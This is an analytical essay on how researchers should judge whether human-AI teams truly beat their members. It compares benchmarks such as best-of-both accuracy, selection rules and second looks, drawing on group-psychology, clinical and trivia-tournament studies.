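| | AI 40% certain | AI 90% certain |
|---|---|---|
| One person without advice | 56% | 72% |
| One person with advice | 54% | 91% |
| Ten people without advice | 81% | 89% |
| Ten people with advice | 53% | 95% |
| Ten people with advice and the AI's certainty | 62% | 95% |

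On images where the AI was unsure, increasing the group from one person to ten added 25 points when people worked without advice, but there was no gain when they had it. Groups with advice did better than groups without it only on images where the AI was more than about 81% certain.

The last row comes from another 152 participants, who saw both the AI's recommendation and how certain it was. Individually, they were hardly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation, and the researchers see no meaningful improvement from showing certainty. The fitted lines suggest that showing certainty did help groups on the hard images, presumably because fewer people repeated the AI's mistakes.

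Withholding advice is another option. Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, use a model to show that as a group gets larger, the harm from wrong advice grows relative to the benefit from right advice. They recommend withholding more advice from larger groups, and doing so made groups more accurate in an experiment with images.

### Answering before the advice arrives

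Advice did less damage in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. Advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, compared with drops of 16.1 and 14.4 points in Shi and colleagues' study. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, people gained about 3 points overall.

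These people tended to keep their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Ignoring good advice was therefore a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Shi and colleagues showed their raters the AI's suggestions without first asking for an answer, so the raters had none of their own to defend. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether asking first would preserve more corrections. They also propose giving raters evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to better use of AI in earlier research on fact-checking.

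Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure that keeps the answers independent. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The procedure did better overall because the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, and the AI was right much more often than wrong. But where the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, so the second person and the AI often outvoted a correction by the first person.

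### Learning from the AI

People may also learn from an AI and become able to correct more of its errors. Suppose an AI highlights a faint texture on lung scans, and a radiologist learns that the texture is an early sign of disease. On a later scan, a pacemaker causes the AI to misread the image, but the radiologist recognises the texture. The team now has a correct answer that neither would have given before. If the radiologist recognised the texture only on scans that the AI also read correctly, the radiologist would become more accurate but would not correct any more of the AI's errors.

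Most experiments give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled in 2024. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback in any condition.

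Teams that received explanations from the AI but no feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations below their better member (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 below). Teams that received both performed 0.30 above, but the interval ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above, and the estimate came from only 24 results. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that people need to find out who was right to learn which explanations to trust.

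No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could come from something else about the studies that gave feedback. Better team scores also don't show that people learned about the task itself, because they may only have learned when to believe the AI. In three studies with data on each case, people moved closer to a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals. This can raise a team's accuracy while making its members more alike.

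An experimenter could test whether working with an AI widens a team's range by having people answer new questions without its help, before and after several weeks of working with it. If they afterward correctly answered a larger share of the questions the AI gets wrong, they would have learned something the team could use.

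## What a gain must be compared with

A study that credits a person and an AI with achieving something together may be making any of three claims:

- The team produced some new correct answers.
- The new correct answers outnumber the lost ones, meaning the instances that the better member had right and the team got wrong.
- The team's accuracy exceeds best-of-both accuracy.

Best-of-both accuracy is what a team would reach by always picking the right answer when either party had it. A team that exceeds it must have gained more correct answers than it lost, and a team that gained more than it lost must have produced some new ones. The reverse doesn't hold. In Hemmer and colleagues' 25-instance example, the team finds 3 new correct answers and loses 2 that the AI had right, but it gets only 16 instances right, compared with 20 for best-of-both.

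The shortfall is 4 because the team produced 3 new answers but didn't use 7 correct answers it had available, 2 from the AI and 5 from the person. A researcher who counted all 7 as lost would conclude that the losses outnumber the gains, so a study has to specify which answers it counts.

For most decisions, a hospital needs to know whether its teams do better than the best rule it could actually use. The teams don't have to exceed best-of-both accuracy, because no hospital has a rule that always picks the right answer.

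### Six comparisons

An experimenter can calculate six scores without letting the person and the AI interact. The table lists them for the 25-instance example, from easiest to hardest to beat. The scores for the random pick, the better member and the perfect pick come from the example, and the other three are invented.

| Comparison | Right out of 25 | What a team shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
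| Random pick between the two answers | 11 | It does better than settling disagreements by coin toss |
| Better member | 12 | It gained something that following one member throughout would have missed |
| More confident answer | 13 | It used more than the two levels of confidence |
| Trained picker | 14 | It used something the picker had no access to, or had not learned to use |
| Average of the two parties' probabilities | 15 | It did more than mix the original answers by a fixed rule |
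| Perfect pick | 20 | Some of its correct answers are new |

A trained picker is a program that has learned from past cases which party's answer to choose, using signs such as the type of question and each party's confidence. Any selection rule would have to choose the right party in 14 of the 18 disagreements to match the interacting team's score of 16.

Random picking comes first because its accuracy is the average of the two members' accuracies. It can therefore never beat the better member, as Guo and colleagues note in their work on confidence rules. The order of the middle rows is less certain. Following the more confident member can be worse than following the better one if the weaker member is overconfident, and a picker trained on few cases may do worse than a simple rule. A team should therefore beat the strongest of these rules, not just the one the experimenter tried.

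The experimenter must train the picker, and choose any weights for the average, on questions not used in the test, because otherwise both would score too high. Even then, a trained picker has an advantage over most participants, who never find out which past answers were right. If participants do worse than the picker, that is weak evidence that they judge badly, but it suggests that an organisation would do better with a rule.

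When answers are numbers, the average of the human's and the AI's estimates can be more accurate than the better of the two. A team that estimates house prices therefore has to beat both the average and the better estimate for each house before its gain is evidence of anything more than averaging or selection.

### Groups of people

Psychologists faced the same problem with human groups long before AI. In an experiment in the early 1930s, Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three husbands and their wives had to cross a river in a boat that held three. Only the husbands could row, and no wife could be with another man unless her husband was there. Three of the 21 individuals solved it (14%), compared with three of the five groups (60%). Shaw attributed the groups' better results to the interaction within them.

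Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, pointed out that a group would do better even if its members never helped each other, because it only needs one member who can solve the puzzle. If each of n people has a probability p of solving it independently, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If two people each have a 70% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The same calculation gives 46% for Shaw's groups of four, based on the individuals' 14% success rate. The groups' 60% was higher, but with only five groups the difference could easily be due to chance. This calculation did fail on another puzzle, which three of the groups solved but none of the individuals did.

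The formula estimates the accuracy of a perfect pick when nobody recorded the members' own answers. For a person and an AI with different accuracies, p and q, it becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which still assumes that their errors are independent. An experimenter who has both members' independent answers should instead count the instances that at least one of them got right. In the 25-instance example, the formula predicts about 17 right answers but the count is 20, so a team with 18 would seem to have beaten a perfect pick when it hadn't. On Xu and colleagues' test questions, the formula gives 84% but the count gives 77.8%, so a team that scored 80% would have correctly answered some questions that both members got wrong, even though its score was below the formula's estimate.

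Lorge and Solomon's title refers to "eureka" problems, whose solutions are easy to recognise once somebody finds them. A perfect pick is a realistic standard on such problems because the member who has the solution can convince the others. It is also realistic when a person and an AI write a program they can test, but much less so when they make a diagnosis that nobody can confirm for months.

Their second model divides a puzzle into stages and lets a different member solve each one. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and two people each have an independent 50% chance of solving each stage. One person alone solves 25% of such puzzles, and at least one of the two succeeds on 44% if they work separately. If they pool their work after each stage, they get through each stage 75% of the time and so solve 56% of the puzzles. As with the programming task divided between a person and an AI, passing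 on partial solutions is enough to beat a perfect pick, even though the two people here are equally good at both stages.

Shaw's records fit this explanation. On the river puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did. Lorge and Solomon reproduced the groups' 60% success rate almost exactly by assuming that 15% of people can solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. But they chose those percentages to fit the result, so the match shows only that pooling could explain it.

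In 1964, Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow introduced the term "assembly bonus" for a result that neither a single member nor a combination of the members' separate efforts could have achieved. According to Propp's *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect*, critics have responded that a group can at best match the sum of its parts.

Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported such a bonus in 1989. Students took course tests alone and then immediately retook them in groups, and 215 of 222 groups scored higher than their best member. However, this compares each group only with its best member, who may know less than the group's members know between them. If one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test and another knows the answers to questions 4 to 10, they can get all ten right by relying on whoever knows each answer.

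*Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992) contains both sides of the dispute that followed. Scott Tindale and James Larson used computer simulations and new data to argue that the groups had very probably shown no assembly bonus. Groups scored lower than they would have if they had correctly answered every question that at least one member knew the answer to. Michaelsen's side replied that the simulations were wrong and the new data too limited, and neither side changed its position.

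Even if Tindale and Larson were right about the scores, the student groups could still have found some answers that no member had, as the interacting team did in the 25-instance example. To find out, one would have to look at the questions that every member of a group got wrong alone.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) reports later experiments in which groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds to solve a code than the best of an equal number of people working alone. In the code, ten letters stood for ten numbers. In each round, participants proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. Everyone saw the same problem, unlike in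 a hidden profile, where members have different facts.

The result may not apply to a person working with one AI, because Scientific American reports that pairs did no better than two people working separately. The result also depends on the task. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) reports that four people working together to discover a rule matched only the second-best of four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, though they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones.

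### Pairs who never spoke

A pair's whole advantage over its better member can arise without any conversation. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami et al., 2010), pairs of people judged faint visual signals and, when they disagreed, talked until they reached a joint decision. Pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member as long as they could communicate freely, but pairs with very different eyesight did worse.

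In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave the same task to 38 people who worked alone and rated their confidence in each answer. He then matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs who had never met, and gave each pair the answer of whichever member was more confident. These imaginary pairs were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for their better members, and 18 of the 19 outscored their better member. Adding a third person raised the score to 71.9%.

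Bahrami and colleagues' pairs may well have gained by telling each other how sure they were, and Koriat considers his results consistent with that. But a simple rule that compares written confidence ratings can produce the same kind of gain, so researchers who want to attribute a gain to conversation need to show that real pairs do better than this rule.

The rule backfires on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat also analysed judgements about which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, including some deliberately misleading pairs of shapes and lines:

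| | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |

On the misleading items, people would have done better by taking the less confident answer, which was right 31.9% of the time.

He explains this with a model in which people draw clues from a shared stock of knowledge and feel confident when most of their clues point the same way. Confidence then tracks how popular an answer is, and popular answers are usually but not always right. The more confident of two people is probably right if they disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

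A person and an AI may have different clues, so the AI could be confidently right about a question that misleads most people. It could also have learned the popular mistake from people's writing. An experimenter can find out which by testing the confidence rule separately on questions that most people get wrong.

The two parties' confidence ratings also have to be comparable. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. Without a similar step, the answer of an AI that always reports 99% would be chosen in every disagreement. Averaging may be safer when nobody knows whether confidence predicts accuracy. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) recommend it for combining one person's repeated judgements.

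### Answering twice without an AI

Having people answer before and after they see the AI's answer provides the independent answers that the six comparisons need, but it also gives people a second try. They might have made some of the improvement by looking at the question again, even without seeing the AI's answer.

A second answer can be "new" and correct by luck. The two guessers described earlier, a person and an AI that each have a 70% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, are both wrong on about 9 questions out of 100. If the person answers all 100 again with the same chance of success and no help, they will get about 6 of those 9 right. An experimenter who counted only new correct answers would count those 6, even though the person's accuracy is still 70% because they also get some questions wrong that they had right before.

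People can also gain accuracy from their own second answer. Koriat had 50 people judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and took whichever of each person's two answers was more confident. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. The gain was smaller than for two different people, because someone who answers twice tends to repeat the same mistakes. The correlation between the two answers was 0.63 for the same person and 0.02 for two different people.

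Seven clinical studies analysed by Campagner and colleagues show why this matters for human-AI teams. In each, doctors answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. In the study of bowel lesions, the doctor and the AI were both wrong 1,371 times, and the doctor then switched to the right diagnosis in 245 of those (18%). The analysis treats each diagnosis as a choice between two options, so the AI had supported the doctor's wrong answer and can hardly have prompted the switch to the right one. The doctors also abandoned 173 of the 6,637 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with (2.6%).

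If the doctors had changed their minds at those rates on every case without seeing the AI's answers, they would have gained about 226 correct diagnoses overall. The actual gain was 359, so a second look could account for more than half of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the cases on which the AI agreed with the doctor may have been easier or harder than the others, and the AI's agreement may have discouraged doctors from reconsidering.

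In four of the other studies, the teams failed to beat the AI, and doctors corrected at most about 1% of the diagnoses that both they and the AI had got wrong. In the three studies where teams beat both members, doctors corrected between 18% and 71% of such diagnoses. The successful teams may have had more useful exchanges, or their doctors may have had more to gain from looking again. Having doctors look twice without an AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the studies is described as doing this.

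### Giving the AI a second attempt

An AI that revises its answer after talking to a person also gets a second attempt, so it needs a similar control. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example without people. A small language model, Qwen 3 4B, attempted 500 competition mathematics problems eight times each. It then read all eight attempts at each problem and wrote a new solution. In a control condition, it read and reworked only one attempt.

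| Method | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 79% |
| Reworking one attempt | 80% |
| Most common answer among eight attempts | 81% |
| New solution written after reading eight attempts | 85% |

Reworking one attempt added only 1 point, so most of the gain from reading eight attempts came from comparing different solutions. But by default the model saw only the attempts, not the original problem, so the control may underestimate how much the model could gain from reconsidering the problem.

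Most of the 4-point gain over the most common answer must have come from choosing a correct answer that was in the minority, because the model found a correct answer that none of the eight attempts contained on only about 1% of problems. We would also need to know how often the method missed a correct answer that at least one attempt had reached to tell whether it beat a perfect pick.

### An experiment with four conditions

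An experimenter could separate the effects of a second look, the AI's answer and a full exchange by randomly assigning people to four conditions. Everyone would work on the same questions for the same total time. The AI would answer every question in advance, and people in every condition except the first would give an independent answer before continuing.

Suppose the AI gets 75 of 100 questions right, best-of-both accuracy is 90%, and the results are as follows:

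| Condition | What people do | Right out of 100 | New correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Answer once | 70 | Not applicable |
| Second look | Answer, then reconsider without the AI | 73 | 2 |
| Answer only | Answer, then see the AI's answer | 80 | 2 |
| Full exchange | Answer, then discuss the question with the AI | 84 | 5 |

An experimenter who tested only the full exchange would credit the AI with 5 new correct answers, but people found 2 of those just by looking again. The discussion added 3 new correct answers and 4 points of accuracy beyond what people achieved by seeing the AI's answer. The team's accuracy of 84 is still below the perfect pick's 90. Before choosing the discussion over a rule, the experimenter would also have to compare it with a trained picker and an average.

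The solo condition is a check on the first answers in the other three. People who know they will get another chance may put less effort into their first answer, which would lower best-of-both accuracy and make the team's final score look more impressive. If first answers in the other conditions are clearly worse than the solo answers, people are probably holding back effort. Paying people for accurate first answers would help prevent this.

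Each person should stay in one condition, because people may apply what they learn from the AI to later questions. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argue in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* that people become more accurate individually while working in groups. If the same happens with an AI, someone who moved from the full exchange to the second look would make the second look seem more effective than it is.

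The experiment would also have to be large. In the example, both sides are wrong on only 10 of the 100 questions, and the full exchange solves 5 of these while the second look solves 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the experimenter would need about 40 such cases in each condition, which means about 400 answers per condition. If several people answered the same questions, their results would not be fully independent, and the experimenter would need more answers.

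## What experiments show against those comparisons

Few experiments compare a team even with its better member. Of the 451 experiments on generative AI that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in October 2026, only 54 also tested the AI alone. In those 54, teams did worse on average than their better member, with an effect of −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18) across 171 results. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average effect of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

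These figures are differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.35 means that teams score 3.5 points lower than their better member would alone. The comparison slightly understates how well teams do, because chance tends to make the higher of two measured scores a little too high. Leaving out eight outlying experiments also shrinks the newer figure to −0.20. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and both show a loss.

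The average combines opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than their better member when that member was the person (an effect of 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (−0.54). Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies showed the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

In the 2026 analysis, teams also compared more favourably with their better member when the person and the AI divided the work (p = 0.031), though they didn't necessarily beat that member. The researchers tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the result as a lead for future experiments. Their 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance. The average effect in those was 0.22, but the true effect could easily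 be zero.

A direct attempt at dividing the work had mixed results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least sure about into subtasks, give people the uncertain subtasks, and combine the answers. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. It made no difference on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive, where the subtasks covered the surface topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

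Neither of the pooled analyses compares teams to a selection rule or counts new correct answers. The 2024 analysis also included only studies with scores for the person alone and the AI alone, so it left out tasks that one of them can't do without the other, which may be the tasks where collaboration adds most.

### The trivia tournament

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded the answers needed for a more detailed comparison. They ran two trivia tournaments, one in person and one online, on June 14 and 21, 2025 (QANTA, *2025 Competition Results*). The 23 players were experienced competitors, split into nine teams. Before each game, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool of agents that outside participants had built. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and AI, but in different ways.

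On the relevant questions, the human players first agreed on an answer among themselves, and the organisers recorded it. The players then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, discussed the question again and gave a final answer, which could be their original one, an AI's or a new one. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. The players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI reasoned correctly but miscounted and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence, and the team kept its original answer.

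The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions:

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Human players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Perfect pick between the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Perfect pick among the players' first answer and both AIs' | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Gor and colleagues emphasise that the teams beat a perfect pick between the AIs' answers, whose accuracy they round to three quarters, but this comparison leaves out the players' own first answers. On 3.6% of the questions the players were right and both AIs were wrong, so a team could beat the perfect pick by almost as much as these teams did just by keeping those answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever the players or either AI had one would give a score of 81.2%. The teams exceeded this ceiling by 0.5 points, or about 7 answers out of 1,440. The version published in conference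 proceedings in July 2026 gives 81.4% for the teams and 80.5% for the ceiling, a margin of about 13 answers.

A margin of 7 answers is too small to prove that any of them were new, because human judges graded the teams' answers while a computer program graded the AIs'. If the program rejected an AI's correct answer because of its wording and the team then adopted that answer, the team's answer would look new. Seven such cases would account for the whole margin.

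### How many of the answers were new

Gor and colleagues also report that teams reached correct answers in 5.5% of cases where neither the humans nor the AI had been right at first. They don't give the count behind this figure. Such cases made up 18.8% of the 1,440 decisions, or about 271, so read literally, the figure means about 15 new correct answers. If it is a share of all 1,440 decisions, there were about 79.

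Other published rates fit neither reading. The players kept 98.0% of their own correct answers, and when they were wrong and an AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 94.4% of the time. These two rates would give a score of 78.2%. The remaining 3.5 points, or about 50 answers, would have to be correct answers that neither the players nor an AI had given alone.

The figure of 79 is especially hard to accept. Only 7.7% of the final answers, about 111, differed from both AIs' answers. About 45 of those must have been correct first answers that the players kept, so at most 66 could be new. These estimates are rough, because one breakdown of the results covers 1,664 decisions instead of 1,440. Gor and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check the figure by counting.

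A count of new correct answers would also have to consider both AIs' answers. If the 5.5% refers to only one AI, some of the "new" answers may have come from the other. An AI's explanation can also mention the right answer even though the AI settled on a wrong one. If the team picks up the right answer from that explanation, it still counts as new under the definitions used so far.

Further discussion among the players could explain new answers as well. Teams discussed each question again after seeing the AIs' answers, and no team had a second discussion without seeing those answers. Some players may even have known the answer from the start. Gor and colleagues note that they record the humans as wrong when one player has the right answer but the team gives another. QANTA describes a question about Luxembourg City in which teams had already discussed Luxembourg when the AIs' suggestions,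 Bonn and Brussels, drew them away from it. A second discussion could also bring back a good suggestion that the team had dropped in the first.

The tournament is much better evidence that people can select well. Xu and colleagues' best routing rule achieved almost none of the available gain, while the tournament teams scored about as high as a perfect pick. They did so by using their own knowledge. Gor and colleagues looked at cases in which a team changed its answer without adopting one the AIs shared, and at least one available answer was right. Teams that relied on their knowledge of the subject were right in 210 of 231 such cases. Teams that relied on the AIs' stated confidence were right in 6 of 11, which is too few cases to conclude much, but confidence was also a poor guide in the tournament as a whole.

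Trivia suits this kind of selection because a player who can't recall a name may recognise it at once. The players also got plenty of practice with their AI teammates, and over the tournament teams became better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed.

The AIs date from 2025 or earlier, and on these questions they ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, all far behind current ones. A stronger AI would probably leave fewer questions that only the players could answer, and those already made up only 3.6%.

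### Gains for the group and gains for each person

A group's average score can also improve without anyone gaining from collaboration, if weaker players copy the AI and stronger players ignore it. In their study of an inventory game, Baek and colleagues therefore distinguish population-level gains, which are gains in the average, from individual-level gains, in which a person beats both their own solo score and the AI's.

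Their method gives only the minimum share of people with an individual-level gain, and the true share can be much higher. Suppose two people score 10 and 0 alone, the AI scores 6, and the two scores with the AI's help are 10 and 6. The average rises from 5 to 8, above the AI's 6. If the stronger person ignored the AI and the weaker one copied it, neither beat both their own solo score and the AI's, so neither had an individual-level gain. If the weaker person rose to 10 and the stronger one dropped to 6, half of the people had such a gain. The method gives a minimum of zero in both cases because it doesn't match each person's score alone to their score with the AI.

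In the experiment, the minimum shares for the three products are about 60%, 30% and 36%, with 95% intervals that start at 36.0%, 12.0% and 15.6%. Baek and colleagues take this as evidence that some people gained on each product, but the evidence is weaker than the intervals suggest. The method measures the largest gap in one direction between two sets of scores. Because the result can't be negative, chance differences push it upwards, and an interval will almost always exclude zero. With 23 people in each group, a standard test for such gaps (the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) requires a gap of about 36 percentage points for significance at the usual 5% level, or somewhat less when many scores are tied. The first product is well above that threshold, the third is borderline and the second is below it.

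Even a real individual gain could come from selection. Baek and colleagues compare scores for whole games, each made up of many orders. A player who followed the AI on most orders and their own judgement on the rest could beat both the AI's score and their own solo score, even if every order was one that the player or the AI would have placed alone.

In one game, players sometimes corrected an AI mistake that a person playing alone might also have avoided. Certain deliveries never arrived, but the ordering formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes didn't account for this, so players ordered more than the model recommended.

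Teams also scored higher when the player made the final decision. Players who placed the orders themselves after reading the model's advice scored 0.534 on average. When the model placed the orders and players could only give it general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 the model scored with no human involved.

### Counting new answers and losses

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

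The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of these cases, so the physicians would have done better to copy it. They also show what happened for each combination of first answers:

| Independent answers | Decisions | Physician right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Neither right | 44 | 0 |
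| Total | 736 | 608 |

The physicians found no new correct answers, since all 110 of their corrections were on questions that the AI had got right. By Hemmer and colleagues' formulas, the inherent effect is 31 and the collaborative effect is −67, because the physicians ended up wrong on 67 questions that the AI alone had right. Choosing perfectly between the physicians' and the AI's answers would have scored 692, or 94.0%.

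With only 44 chances, a low rate of new answers could have gone unnoticed, but a rate above about 7% is unlikely. The physicians could also read the AI's sources and might have found a third answer there. Instead, the sources seem to have affected whether they believed the AI. Chanda and colleagues found that when a physician had been right and the AI wrong, those who thought a source supported the AI gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 among those who saw no such support.

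The next table compares these results with the estimates for the trivia tournament and the bowel lesion figures from Campagner and colleagues' analysis. For trivia, the 43 unused answers are the 50 new answers minus the 7 by which the teams beat a perfect pick.

| Experiment | Neither side right at first | New correct answers | Available correct answers not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, skin conditions | 44 | 0 | 84 |
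| Gor and colleagues, trivia | About 271 | About 50 | About 43 |
| Campagner and colleagues, bowel lesions | 1,371 | 245 | At least 424 |

The trivia teams and the doctors who assessed bowel lesions seem to have solved nearly a fifth of the cases that the humans and the AI had both first got wrong. These results don't show that working with an AI produced the new answers, because the doctors also had a second look and the trivia players had a second discussion. However, a second look didn't help the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment on any of the 44 questions.

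Xu and colleagues tested a form of help that could have produced new answers. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on 122 test questions where the model was unsure. With this help, people were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% without it and 37.7% for the model alone, a lead over the model of less than one question. The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

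The published results of other experiments, including both of Hemmer and colleagues', can't fill in such a table. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports how often physicians corrected a wrong first diagnosis after seeing an AI's suggestion and how often they gave up a right one. Corrections outweighed losses for every attending physician. But these rates don't show whether a corrected diagnosis was the AI's own or one that neither the physician nor the AI had proposed.

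*ChatBench* (2025) measured the accuracy of people alone, of AI alone and of people using the AI. The first two accuracies on a question only moderately predicted the third. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.55 when people answered first and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. The remaining variation may come partly from the interaction between the person and the AI, from random variation in each question's score, and from how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes, which the two averages can't show.

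Even an exact count of new correct answers can overstate what an exchange achieved. *L2CU* (2026) trains a program to combine a person's answer with an AI's, and the program is sometimes right when both are wrong because it learns from past cases which mistakes tend to occur together. If the picture has usually shown a husky when a person said "wolf" and the AI said "fox", the program can answer "husky", even though the person and the AI never communicated. To credit a conversation with new correct answers, researchers would have to train such a program on other cases, run it on the same pairs of first answers and count how many of the new correct answers it also finds.
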